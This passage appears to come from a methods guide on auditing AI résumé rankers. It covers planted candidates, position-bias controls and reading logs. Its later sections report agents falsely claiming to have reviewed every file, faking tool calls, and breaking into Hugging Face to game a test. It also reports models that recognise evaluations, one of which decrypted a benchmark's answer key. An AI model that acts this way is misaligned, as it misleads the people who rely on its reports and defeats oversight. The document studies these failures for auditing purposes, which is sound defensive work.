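Some real applicants will also have a strength that the advert doesn't mention. For example, a pharmacist who wrote the standard textbook on sterile medicines might deserve to rank above the plant. The auditor can remove that person from the test pool, or tell the ranker to use only the listed criteria if the employer gives the same instruction in normal use.

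To count ties, the auditor has to read the whole pool, which is the work the employer hoped to avoid. But the auditor only has to do this once, because they can reuse applications from an old vacancy for many runs, with a different planted candidate each time.

### What strong and defective plants reveal

A ranker that misses a strong plant either didn't read the decisive content or read it and misjudged it. If the ranker shortlists the plant, it probably read enough to see the candidate's strengths, though it may have been lucky.

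A defective plant gives its clearest evidence when the ranker shortlists it. A ranker choosing 10 applications from 200 rarely picks one it never opened, so something in the application probably attracted it, and it then either failed to read the disqualifying fact or ignored it. Both failures can happen in one run. In a security audit described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reported none of four planted defects, and it had never opened three of the four files that contained them.

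Leaving a defective planted application off the shortlist is little evidence that the ranker read it, since a ranker that picked ten of the 200 applications at random would leave it out 95% of the time. The result is informative only if the same application would have made the shortlist without the defect. So the auditor also needs to run a clean version, identical except for the disqualifying fact, in the same positions in the list.

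Suppose the ranker shortlists the clean version in 16 of 20 runs and the defective version in 6 of 20. It left out the defective version 14 times, but it also left out the clean one four times, so the defect probably explains only about ten of the 14 omissions. In the roughly 16 runs where the ranker would have shortlisted the clean version, it shortlisted the defective one six times, or 38%. Counting all 14 omissions as successes would have put the failure rate at only 30%. If the ranker had shortlisted the clean version in only six runs as well, there would be no sign that it had read the defect.

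The defect has to be as indisputable as the strengths. A pharmacist without a current registration can't legally do the job, so no amount of experience makes up for the lack of one. A two-year career gap or a run of short jobs is a poor choice of defect, because many recruiters would overlook it in an outstanding candidate.

### Three checks before use

Each plant should pass three checks before it enters a pool.

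When the ranker reads the plant and the advert with no other applicants, it should give the correct verdict nearly every time. If it doesn't, the plant is unclear or the ranker can't judge it, and a miss in the full pool wouldn't show that the ranker failed to read the plant.

The auditor deletes the decisive fact from a planted candidate, or replaces it with something ordinary, which should change the ranker's verdict. If the ranker still ranks the candidate highly, something else is responsible for the rank, and a hit on the original candidate doesn't show that the ranker read the decisive fact.

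The auditor tests the ranker on fragments of the plant, such as the summary, the first half or the paragraph that a search would return. No fragment should be enough for the ranker to reach the correct verdict. If the first half is enough, a hit in the full pool shows only that the ranker read the first half.

These checks conflict. A plant whose rank depends on five facts in five places exposes partial reading well, but it is also easier to misjudge and may fail when read alone. Two facts far apart in the text are usually a good compromise.

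### One résumé and its defective version

The hospital's advert requires a current registration, five years in hospital pharmacy and two years in charge of a sterile-medicines unit. The auditor's first draft of the strong plant opens with a short summary, followed by the latest job, which is running the clean rooms that prepare chemotherapy and intravenous feeds, with nine staff, from 2022 to 2026. Two ordinary hospital jobs follow, going back to 2014. The last line gives a registration valid to 31 October 2027, which the defective version changes to 31 October 2025.

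When the ranker reads each version alone, the strong one passes the check but the defective one fails, because the ranker recommends an interview and adds that the hospital should confirm the renewal. That is a fair response, since people often forget to update their résumés. The auditor rewrites the registration line as "Registration ended 31 October 2025, not renewed", and the ranker rejects the application. The auditor gives the strong version a line of similar length, "Registration renewed to 31 October 2027".

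Next, the auditor changes the candidate's clean-room job to one in an outpatient dispensary, also with nine staff. The ranker turns the candidate down for lack of experience with sterile medicines, so the clean-room job was decisive. The defective version needs no separate check, because correcting the registration gives the strong version, which the ranker recommends.

The first draft of the planted résumé fails when the auditor tests it in fragments. The ranker recommends an interview from the summary and latest job alone, so a ranker that cut every résumé in half would still rank this candidate correctly. The auditor moves the clean-room work to the middle job (2018 to 2022) and makes the latest job an ordinary one on the wards, so the first half is no longer enough to justify an interview.

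Given only the paragraph about the clean rooms, the ranker still recommends an interview, even though that paragraph doesn't mention registration. Rewriting can't easily fix this, because models often overlook what a text leaves out. The defective version solves the problem. It contains the same paragraph, so a ranker that read only that paragraph would shortlist both versions. To get both right, it has to read the middle job and the last line.

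| Text given to the ranker | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full résumé, registration current | Interview | The plant is too weak or unclear |
| Full résumé, registration ended | Reject | The defect is unclear, or the ranker ignores it |
| Clean rooms replaced by a dispensary | Reject | Something else earns the place |
| First half only | Reject | A hit shows only that the ranker read the first half |
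| Clean-room paragraph only | Reject | The strong version needs its defective partner |

The two versions must never be in the same pool, because a careful ranker would notice two nearly identical careers and might reject both as fraudulent.

### Plants that stand out from the pool

A plant that passes all three checks can still stand out from the other applications for the wrong reason, most simply because its wording is odd. If 199 applicants write about "dispensing" and "ward rounds" and the plant has "orchestrated pharmaceutical excellence", a ranker that skims for unusual text may stop at the plant. Auditors can avoid this by building the plant from phrases in the real applications, with the same mix of formatting, abbreviations and small mistakes.

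Keywords are harder to avoid, because a strong candidate has what the advert asks for. If a plant copies the advert's phrases, a ranker can find it by matching words, which is the weakness Chroma criticised in ordinary needle tests. The auditor can describe the plant's experience in other words, as with the clean rooms above, and have some weaker applicants use the advert's terms. For example, a search for "sterile-medicines unit" would find a pharmacist who "visited the sterile-medicines unit during training" but isn't qualified to run it.

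The auditor can test for this by ranking the pool with BM25, the keyword formula, using the advert as the query. If BM25 puts the plant in the top ten, a hit is weak evidence that the ranker read the plant, and the plant needs rewriting. Candidates can be written that defeat keyword matching. In Chen and Xiao's tests, BM25 scored the stronger candidate higher in only 48.8% of pairs, which is about chance.

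If a keyword filter discards a plant with no keywords before the model sees it, the audit ought to count that as a failure, because the filter would also discard a real applicant who wrote the same way.

Writing style can also raise a planted candidate's rank. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models write new summaries for 2,245 human-written résumés, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original. After they adjusted for writing quality, the larger models still favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring rounds that shortlisted four of ten résumés, candidates whose summaries the ranking model had written were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen.

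If GPT writes the plants and GPT ranks the pool, the plants may rank highly even when their qualifications barely affect the ranking. Castleman and Shen found no consistent advantage for models judging résumés they had written. But both résumés in each pair came from the same model, so any preference for a model's own writing would have cancelled out.

Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 61 points by telling it to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. This doesn't help an auditor much, because changing the prompt changes the system under test. It is better to write the plants by hand or with another company's model, and to add a decoy made by rewriting an ordinary applicant's text in the plant's style. If the ranker shortlists the decoy too, it is responding to style.

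Style can also cause misses. When Chen and Xiao changed only the wording or layout of pairs of candidates, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the models' decisions about those pairs changed. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so leading models may be more consistent. Still, the auditor should prepare each plant in three or four wordings and discard the plant if the ranker judges only one of them correctly.

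### When the ranker recognises a test

A ranker might also detect the test and read more carefully than usual. The audit would then overstate how carefully the ranker reads in everyday use.

An early sign that this could happen came from a 2024 needle test described in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*. Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence about the best pizza toppings in a collection of documents about programming, startups and careers. It found the sentence, then said the sentence seemed out of place and might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Anthropic warned that the task's contrived design could become a limitation as models improved.

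Models have since become good at telling tests from real use, at least when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' *AUROC* scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best, so the models that employers are adopting now may well score higher.

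A ranker may not think about this unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports how often 15 models treated a task as a test in their written reasoning. For 11 of them, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. The average was 2.7% when the experimental cues came in the user's message and 0.9% when they came through a tool, as a plant in a file would reach an agent.

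Those rates may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a model deliberately trained to act differently during tests, which shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. In an extreme example from March 2026,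 described in the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

The risk is probably smaller for a résumé ranker, because one plant among 199 real applications, submitted in the usual way with the employer's usual prompt, leaves little to recognise. A pool of 200 invented applicants is much easier to recognise as a test, as is a prompt that mentions accuracy or auditing. Reusing plants adds another risk. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recall of tests from training as one way models recognise them, so auditors should keep their plants unpublished and replace them regularly.

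The auditor can also test directly whether a plant passes for a real application. Li and colleagues argue that a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. So the auditor can put the plant among nine real applications, tell the ranker's model that one of the ten is invented, and ask which. A model that guessed would pick the plant about three times in 30 trials. If the model picks it 12 times, the auditor should ask the model how it could tell, treat the answer as a hint rather than an explanation, and rewrite the plant.

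## Placing the plants and running the controls

Once a plant has passed its checks, the auditor has to choose its position in the list, which can decide the result. Under the sliding-window method, for example, an applicant near the end of the list has to get through many more rounds than one near the front. Adding the plant to the end of the file, which is easiest, shows only how the ranker treats the last applicant.

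The auditor moves the same plant through many positions while the other 199 applications keep their order, and records each time whether the ranker shortlists it. If the others moved too, a poor result might come from a rival moving to a better position. Du and Liu did this with real résumés from a recruitment platform in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026). For each job, they took one résumé that a recruiter had approved and 14 from people not matched with the job, then moved the approved one through all 15 positions. The rankings depended heavily on its position, even with GLM-4, a commercial model of more than 100 billion parameters.

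The auditor should choose the plants' positions at random, because regular spacing can line up with the way a ranker divides its work. If a ranker reads in batches of 20, plants at positions 20, 40 and 60 are always last in their batches, and the audit never tests the other 19 positions. The runs should also go in random order. If all the early positions run on Monday and all the late ones on Friday, an update to the model on Wednesday will look like a position effect.

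Labels need to be shuffled too, because models can pick certain labels, such as B or D, more often regardless of which candidates they stand for. Du and Liu therefore shuffled the letters separately from the résumés. An auditor can do the same with applicant numbers if the employer's software allows it. If the software always numbers applicants from the top, each number is tied to a place in the list, and the audit measures their combined effect, which is also what real applicants face.

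The model may not receive the files in the order the auditor uploaded them. Some tools sort files by name, and a keyword filter re-sorts them by score. With such a filter, the plant's wording determines its position, so the auditor has to insert the plant after the filter and test the filter separately.

### How far one candidate can move

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) ran the clearest test of this kind. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to rank 25 films for a user, then moved one film through all 25 places while keeping the rest fixed. They chose films that the user's later viewing gave no reason to recommend. Over 300 lists, the film's average rank in the output differed by 3.09 places between its best and worst starting points. It ranked best when it started in the early middle of the list, and worse when it started at the very front or towards the end.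 In a version of the model altered so that the order of the list could hardly affect it, the difference was only 0.06 places.

The range was wider for fashion products (4.12) and books (6.62). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the descriptions in those lists are less informative about what a user will like, so position has more influence. They also found that moving a film to a favourable position raised it by 1.86 ranks on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description raised it by only 0.33.

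Telling the model to ignore the order didn't help. The researchers tried five wordings, including a list of rules and a request to reason step by step, and the range stayed between 2.93 and 3.20. An employer whose prompt includes "the order of applicants is random" therefore still needs the test.

Search rankers show a similar weakness. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the relevant passage in each of 20 positions and found that existing rankers did worse when it came late. Their model, trained to resist this, scored about the same at every position, but it did slightly worse than the other rankers when the passage was among the first three.

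These are small models, and large ones do better at a simpler task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents, at five places. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst place. The older "Lost in the Middle" problem is therefore now small for this kind of search. But the other 19 documents were random, and the model only had to find a fact, not weigh 20 similar candidates against each other.

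*Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) raises the related objection that moving one relevant passage among irrelevant ones is artificial and amplifies the effect of position. An audit can largely avoid this problem by using real applicants for the job as the other 199 candidates.

### A hundred runs for 200 applications

The auditor can divide the hospital's list of 200 applications into ten bands of 20 places and do ten runs in each band. In every run, the auditor picks the plant's place within the band at random.

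The ten runs should use several different plants, because a single plant's quirks would affect the whole audit. The auditor could write five plants with different careers and pair each with two pools of real applicants, perhaps from the hospital's last two vacancies for this post, to make ten combinations. For each combination, the auditor shuffles the real applicants once, keeps that order, and moves the plant through all ten bands. Every band then gets the same ten combinations, so no band looks bad just because it received the hardest plant.

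The *position curve* plots the hit rate against the plant's position in the list. The table shows invented results for three rankers, as hits out of ten.

| Places | Reads everything | Stops after 120 | Opens 120 files at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 21–40 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 41–60 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 61–80 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 81–100 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 101–120 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 121–140 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
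| 141–160 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 161–180 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 181–200 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| All 100 runs | 97 | 58 | 60 |

The last two rankers have almost the same overall hit rate, so the auditor can distinguish them only by the curve. If the auditor had placed the plant only in the first 120 positions, the ranker that stops there would have looked nearly perfect.

Ten runs are enough to reveal a sharp drop in hit rate like this one, but not a small one. A ranker with a true hit rate of 80% in every band has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer hits in any given band, and a 72% chance of doing so in at least one of the ten bands. One low band is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but chance can't plausibly explain four neighbouring bands with no hits.

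Another option is to test fewer places, with more trials at each. *GOLD PANNING* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2025) tested 11 fixed places in a list of 100 documents, with 50 trials at each, and estimated results for the other places by linear interpolation. On a measure of how well each place separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones, where perfect separation scores 1, the estimates differed from a full measurement by about 0.07 or less on average. This worked because the curves were smooth. A ranker that stops at 120 produces a step in the curve, which interpolation between places 101 and 141 would turn into a slope. Testing random places within each band locates the step better, since a hit at 117 and a miss at 123 leave only a narrow range where it could be.

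One run takes about 180,000 tokens of input, so 100 runs take 18 million. An auditor with a smaller budget could use five bands of 40 places, but the curve would be coarser.

### The place of the decisive fact within the application

A ranker's score may depend on where a fact appears within its document, as well as on where the document appears in the list. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of position within a document in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They gave seven models pairs of short texts that differed in one sentence, such as by an added "not", and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 lowered the score by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points more when the changed sentence was in the first half of the text. For the other five models, the difference was about a point or less. The texts had at most 19 sentences, so for some models a fact's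 position matters even within about a page of text.

Filters can have the same weakness. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* that embedding-based search systems, which compare numerical summaries of texts, do worse when the relevant information comes late in a passage. A ranker that trims each résumé to its opening lines would miss any facts that come later.

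If the decisive fact is always in the same part of the plant, the auditor can't tell a ranker that abandons the list from one that skims every application. The hospital auditor can vary the fact's position without changing the candidate's career. One version of the plant lists courses and training after the jobs, and the other lists them first, which pushes the clean-room job further down. Both versions have to pass the earlier checks.

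This needs no extra runs. In the first pool, the auditor uses the first version in odd-numbered bands and the second in even-numbered bands, then swaps them in the second pool. Each band gets five runs of each version. If the hits disappear after place 120 with both versions, the ranker is probably not finishing the list. If they disappear in every band, but only when the clean-room job comes late in the application, the ranker is probably truncating or skimming each application.

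### One plant in each run

Putting all five plants into the pool together would take only 20 runs, but the plants could then crowd each other out of a shortlist with ten places. Suppose six real applicants also have every qualification in the advert. With the five plants, that makes 11 equally good candidates, so even a perfect ranker has to leave one out. If each is equally likely to be left out, each plant misses one time in 11, and the auditor records a miss rate of about 9% for a ranker that read every application.

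Plants in the same run also tend to fail together. If the model runs out of room after 120 applications, it misses every plant beyond that point. Five misses in one run are therefore much weaker evidence than one miss in each of five runs.

Adding a candidate can also change how a ranker compares the others. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two nurses. The first had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the second had six and three. The researchers then added a third nurse with two and five years, who had less experience than the first in both areas but more than the second in patient care. This shouldn't have affected the choice between the original two, but the models chose the first nurse more often. The effect appeared in all six occupations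 with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4, and a warning in the prompt didn't prevent it.

Both models are old, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, a plant could help or harm a real applicant who resembles it, and running the pool without the plant measures that effect. Two plants could also help or harm each other, which using one plant per run prevents.

### Control runs with the plant alone and in a small pool

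Unless a ranker judges a plant correctly when there is little else to read, missing that plant in the full pool isn't evidence that the ranker failed to inspect it. Roy and colleagues show why auditors can't assume the ranker will pass this simpler test. They had four models judge each of 210 résumés 20 times, with no other applicant in the prompt, for 16,800 evaluations in total. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which a model's average verdict fell after a résumé lost required qualifications. The first figure in each cell is for one missing qualification and the second is for three.

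| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7%, 36% | 64%, 71% | 86%, 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50%, 86% | 93%, 100% | 79%, 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0%, 14% | 43%, 71% | 79%, 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71%, 79% | 79%, 93% | 100%, 100% |

When a résumé lacked three requirements, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave it a lower average score in all 14 jobs, so the gaps had affected its assessment. But it shortlisted the weaker résumé less often in only two of them. An auditor who saw only the shortlisting decisions might conclude that the model hadn't read the weaker résumés for the other 12 jobs.

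The fourth way of asking was the checklist described earlier. With it, models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of removed requirements. If the only defect in an auditor's plants were a missing requirement, MiniMax-M3 could miss about three quarters of them even after reading every word.

Some of these errors may come from the résumés themselves. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts in the relevant fields to compare original and edited résumés, and 20.4% of their 186 judgements went against the intended order. An employer could fairly dispute the intended order of some of those pairs, which is another reason to use plants with large and explicit differences.

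Order mattered in the remaining formats, which compared applicants with each other. The researchers showed each pair of résumés in both orders, and all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, tested in all 24 orders, the strongest was most likely to win when it came last and less likely the closer it was to the top.

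The auditor therefore needs two controls, both using the employer's model and as much of the employer's prompt as possible. In the first, the auditor gives the ranker each plant alone, ten times, and records whether it recommends an interview. In the second, the ranker picks the best candidate from among the plant and nine real applicants whom the plant clearly dominates. The plant takes each of the ten places once, so that a preference for late places isn't mistaken for poor judgement. The share of correct answers in these runs estimates *s*, the *sensitivity when read*, which is the chance that the ranker treats a plant correctly once it has read the decisive content.

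With five plants, the small pools take 50 runs of about 9,000 tokens each, or 2.5% of the tokens in the main runs. Suppose the ranker picks the plant in 47 of these 50 runs but shortlists it in only 58 of the 100 full-sized runs. Misjudging the plants would then explain only about 6 of the 42 misses. If the ranker had picked the plant in only 30 of the 50 small runs, the plants or the ranker's judgement of them would explain nearly all the misses.

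The comparison isn't exact, because picking one applicant from ten is a different task from picking ten from 200, and a long prompt can make a model's judgement worse even when all the text reaches it. But if the prompt is so crowded that an applicant's qualifications no longer affect the ranking, the ranker hasn't inspected that applicant in the sense used here, and the audit should count the miss.

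### The same pool without the plant

The last control is to run the ranker without the plant and compare the two shortlists to see what the plant displaced. If the ranker works properly, the plant should displace only the weakest of the ten candidates. If four names change, either the plant has altered how the ranker compares the others or the shortlist varies from run to run. Repeating the run without the plant several times shows how much the shortlist normally varies.

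These runs can also show which parts of the list the shortlisted people come from, provided every applicant appears in every part. Qiao and colleagues arranged their training data this way by shuffling the list once, cutting it into equal groups and rotating the groups. With ten groups of about 20 applicants, every applicant appears in all ten parts over ten runs. Two pools need 20 such runs, which add about 3.6 million tokens.

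Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, call the resulting measure *top-k exposure*:

$$E_k(p)=\Pr\bigl(\text{candidate is in the top } k \mid \text{it was in input place } p\bigr)$$

If position in the list makes no difference, this equals *k*/*K* everywhere, where *K* is the number of candidates. For a shortlist of ten from 200 it is 5%, so each band should supply one name per shortlist on average, or about 20 of the 200 names produced by the 20 control runs. A ranker that stops after 120 candidates would take about 33 names from each of the first six bands and none from the last four. This evidence comes entirely from real applicants, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plants.

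Bito and colleagues tested three models of three to seven billion parameters on lists of films and books, using 20 different orders of each list. They plotted exposure by place for one model, Llama-3.2-3B, and found that items near the start reached the top five less often than items near the end. Roy and colleagues' models also favoured late places, while those tested by Du and Liu and by Qiao and colleagues did better with early ones. Because the effect of position varies between systems, auditors have to measure it on the one they are auditing.

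### Flat curves from unstable rankers

A flat curve does not always indicate a clean result. Bito and colleagues compared an ordinary ranker with three remedies for position bias. *Bootstrapping* ranks three shuffled copies of the list and combines the results. *SGS* picks the best item, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats. *STELLA* first measures the model's bias at each position, then corrects for it over several shuffled attempts. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B with lists of 25 films.

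| Method | Ranking prompts per list | Relevant film in top five | Pairwise instability | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 55.6% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Bootstrapping | 3 | 54.8% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| SGS | 25 | 56.3% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| STELLA | Up to 10, plus calibration | 59.2% | 0.83 | 0.12 |

*Pairwise instability* measures how much the preference between two films, A and B, depends on where they appear in the list. The researchers divided the list into regions, such as the front, middle and back. For each combination of regions, they calculated how often A beat B, then subtracted the lowest rate from the highest. They averaged this gap over all pairs. A score of 0 means moving the films never changed the preference. With nine combinations and only 20 shuffles, each rate comes from about two observations, so chance inflates all the scores, and differences between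 methods are more informative than the scores themselves. The last column is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

STELLA put relevant films in the top five most often and flattened the exposure curve. But when it was given the same films in different orders, its rankings had almost nothing in common. It was the least consistent method for all three models on both films and books. SGS had a fairly flat curve and the most consistent rankings, but it needed 25 sequential prompts to rank 25 items.

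A lottery shows how this can happen. If a ranker draws ten names at random, every place has an exposure of exactly 5% and the curve is flat. The ranker in the last column of the earlier table is a more realistic case. It opens a different 120 files in each run and leaves 80 applicants unread, but plants do equally well everywhere, so the curve is flat at about 60%. Anyone who looks only for slopes and dips will pass this ranker. The height of the curve matters as much as its shape, and the small-pool controls show how high it should be.

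Low overlap between shortlists from the runs without a plant is another sign that a ranker isn't reading everyone. If this ranker correctly orders everyone it reads, two of its shortlists from the same pool will share only about five of their ten names. A ranker that reads everyone would produce nearly the same list twice, while two random draws would share 0.5 names on average. Overlap can also be low because the applicants ranked eighth to fifteenth are so close that a careful ranker could choose any of them. That wouldn't explain missing a strong plant, which is designed to clearly belong on the shortlist.

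### Applicants who are read and marked down

Position can change a result even when the ranker has read everything. A model that favours the second of only two résumés has very probably read both. A sloping position curve therefore doesn't prove that some applications went unread, and a high hit rate in one part of the list may reflect a bias toward that part.

Comparing the plants with the real applicants helps separate the two. For each place, Byerly and Khashabi measure how often the model picks a relevant document and how often it picks an irrelevant one, then subtract the second rate from the first. An auditor can similarly compare the plant's hit rate in each band with the exposure of the real applicants there in the runs without the plant. Suppose the ranker shortlists 100% of plants and 9% of real applicants in the last band, when 5% would be normal. The ranker favours that band,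 and the perfect hit rate partly reflects the plant's place. If the ranker shortlists 5% of each in a band, it isn't distinguishing an outstanding applicant from an average one there, so the plant's qualifications probably aren't affecting the result.

Intermediate results are harder to interpret. A hit rate of 60% for plants and 3% for real applicants could mean that the ranker reads the band every time and marks down everyone in it, or that it reads the band in only 60% of runs. The small pools help a little in telling these apart. If the plant also does badly when placed last of ten, a bias against late positions may be enough to explain the misses.

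A more direct test is to make the plant better. The auditor changes the pharmacist's four years in charge of the sterile-medicines unit to eight, adds a relevant qualification, and repeats the runs in the weak bands. A preference for certain places should matter less as the candidate's lead grows, but no improvement can help an application that the ranker doesn't read. If the hit rate rises from 60% to 95%, the ranker was reading those applications and marking them down for their place. If it stays at 60%, the ranker probably didn't read the application in about four runs out of ten.

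## Comparing the ranker's answers with records of what it read

If the ranker is an agent that opens files, the software that runs it can keep a *reading log*, a record of every tool call and the text it returned. The auditor can look up application 137, the plant, in the log to see whether any of its text reached the model.

### What a log can prove

A log provides its strongest evidence about files that don't appear in it. If no text from an application entered the agent's context, the agent can't have inspected that application. This holds for real applicants as well as planted ones, so if the agent opened 120 of 200 files in a logged run, the log shows which 80 applicants it skipped.

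An opened file is weaker evidence, because the agent may have read only its first 40 lines. A search for "sterile" may return a single line from each file that contains the word. An agent can also write a script that counts keywords in all 200 files, in which case the model receives 200 numbers and none of the text. The auditor should therefore search the log for the decisive lines, not just the file's name. For the pharmacist, those lines are the clean-room job and the registration.

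A ranker can also lose text after receiving it. Agents on long tasks compress their history when it grows too large. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of models in different harnesses, describes a case in which compression cut about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. This happened in only one of 63 tasks, and the summary kept what the agent needed to continue. But a summary of that length covering 200 applicants would have an average of 39 tokens for each.

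The log has to come from the software, not the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game a test. Nolan Smyth and colleagues recount in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that the agents expected a scorer to inspect their records, and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A résumé ranker has far less reason to fake tool calls, but a list of "files reviewed" that it writes itself still doesn't prove that it read them.

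With a proper log, the auditor can tell whether the ranker missed a plant because it never opened it or because it misjudged it. Suppose the hospital's ranker shortlists the plant in 58 of 100 runs. The log shows that in 38 of the 42 misses, the ranker never opened the plant. In the other four, it read every decisive line, so those were misjudgements. The auditor still needs the plants because the log shows which text reached the ranker, but not whether that text affected the ranking.

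### When all the applications are in one prompt

A model that gets all 200 applications in one prompt opens no files, so it leaves no reading log. The auditor can save the prompt, which shows whether a filter or a length limit removed any applications, but not which of the remaining ones the model used. The auditor can also change an application and see whether the answer changes, or ask the model to quote from the applications, but both checks are weaker than a log.

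In a *deletion check*, the auditor removes one application, runs the ranker again and compares the shortlists. Removing any of the 190 rejected applicants should change nothing whether the ranker read and rejected them or ignored them, so the expected result wouldn't show which happened. Deleting each applicant in turn would take 200 runs and about 36 million tokens, twice what the hospital's 100 planted runs used.

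A changed shortlist is hard to interpret too. Removing applicant 50 moves the 150 applicants behind it forward by one place, which can alter the shortlist by itself. The auditor can avoid this by substituting another text of the same length. Even if the shortlist then changes more than it normally does between runs, this shows only that something in the application, perhaps a keyword or the writing style, had an effect. The check becomes much more useful if the auditor improves a rejected application until it clearly belongs in the top ten, which is the same as planting a candidate.

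In a *quotation check*, the auditor asks the ranker to copy a line from each application and compares the copies with the originals. An invented line is good evidence that the ranker wasn't working from the text, but a correct line proves little. Copying a requested line is a needle task, which strong models can do even for applications that had no effect on their ranking.

The auditor could ask for the quotations before the ranking, in the same answer. This links the quotations more closely to the ranking, but it also makes the model go through the applications one by one, which it may not do in normal use. The result then applies only to employers who use the same prompt.

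### Five file reviews with the log running

Smyth and colleagues, most of them at Tara Research, compared agents' logs with their final reports on a large scale. Their test suite, *OverclaimBench* (September 2026), has five tasks that each require the agent to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files, as an auditor plants candidates.

| Task | Files | Tokens | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
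|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 53,616 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 | A step in a proof is wrong |
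| Planning of a software team's next sprint | 519 | 133,374 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The researchers checked each defect much as an auditor checks a planted candidate. A model given only the relevant files had to report the defect, and it had to report nothing when the researchers removed the defect or withheld any file needed to recognise it.

Each of 12 models ran 20 times on each task. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The largest task filled 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those models didn't skip files for lack of space.

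A file counted as *touched* if a tool call returned at least one line found in no other file. This is a lenient standard, since one such line from a long file is enough. A defect counted as *read* only if tool calls had returned every line needed to recognise it, sometimes from several files.

Even by the lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Claude Fable 5 did best, touching every file in 47 of its 100 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its 40 runs. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of all runs.

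### False claims of a complete review

The prompts asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, so they could easily have admitted skipping files. Across the 774 incomplete runs, agents admitted the gap in 152 reports, didn't mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading because of their effect on the reader, without implying intent. Misleading reports made up 80.4% of the total, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

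In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were literally true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. It had compiled them all, but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and the agent had opened only 136.

Agents claimed a complete review 775 times but touched every file in only 366 runs, so at least 409 of the claims were false. On these tasks, a recruiter who trusted a ranker's claim to have read everything would have been misled more than half the time.

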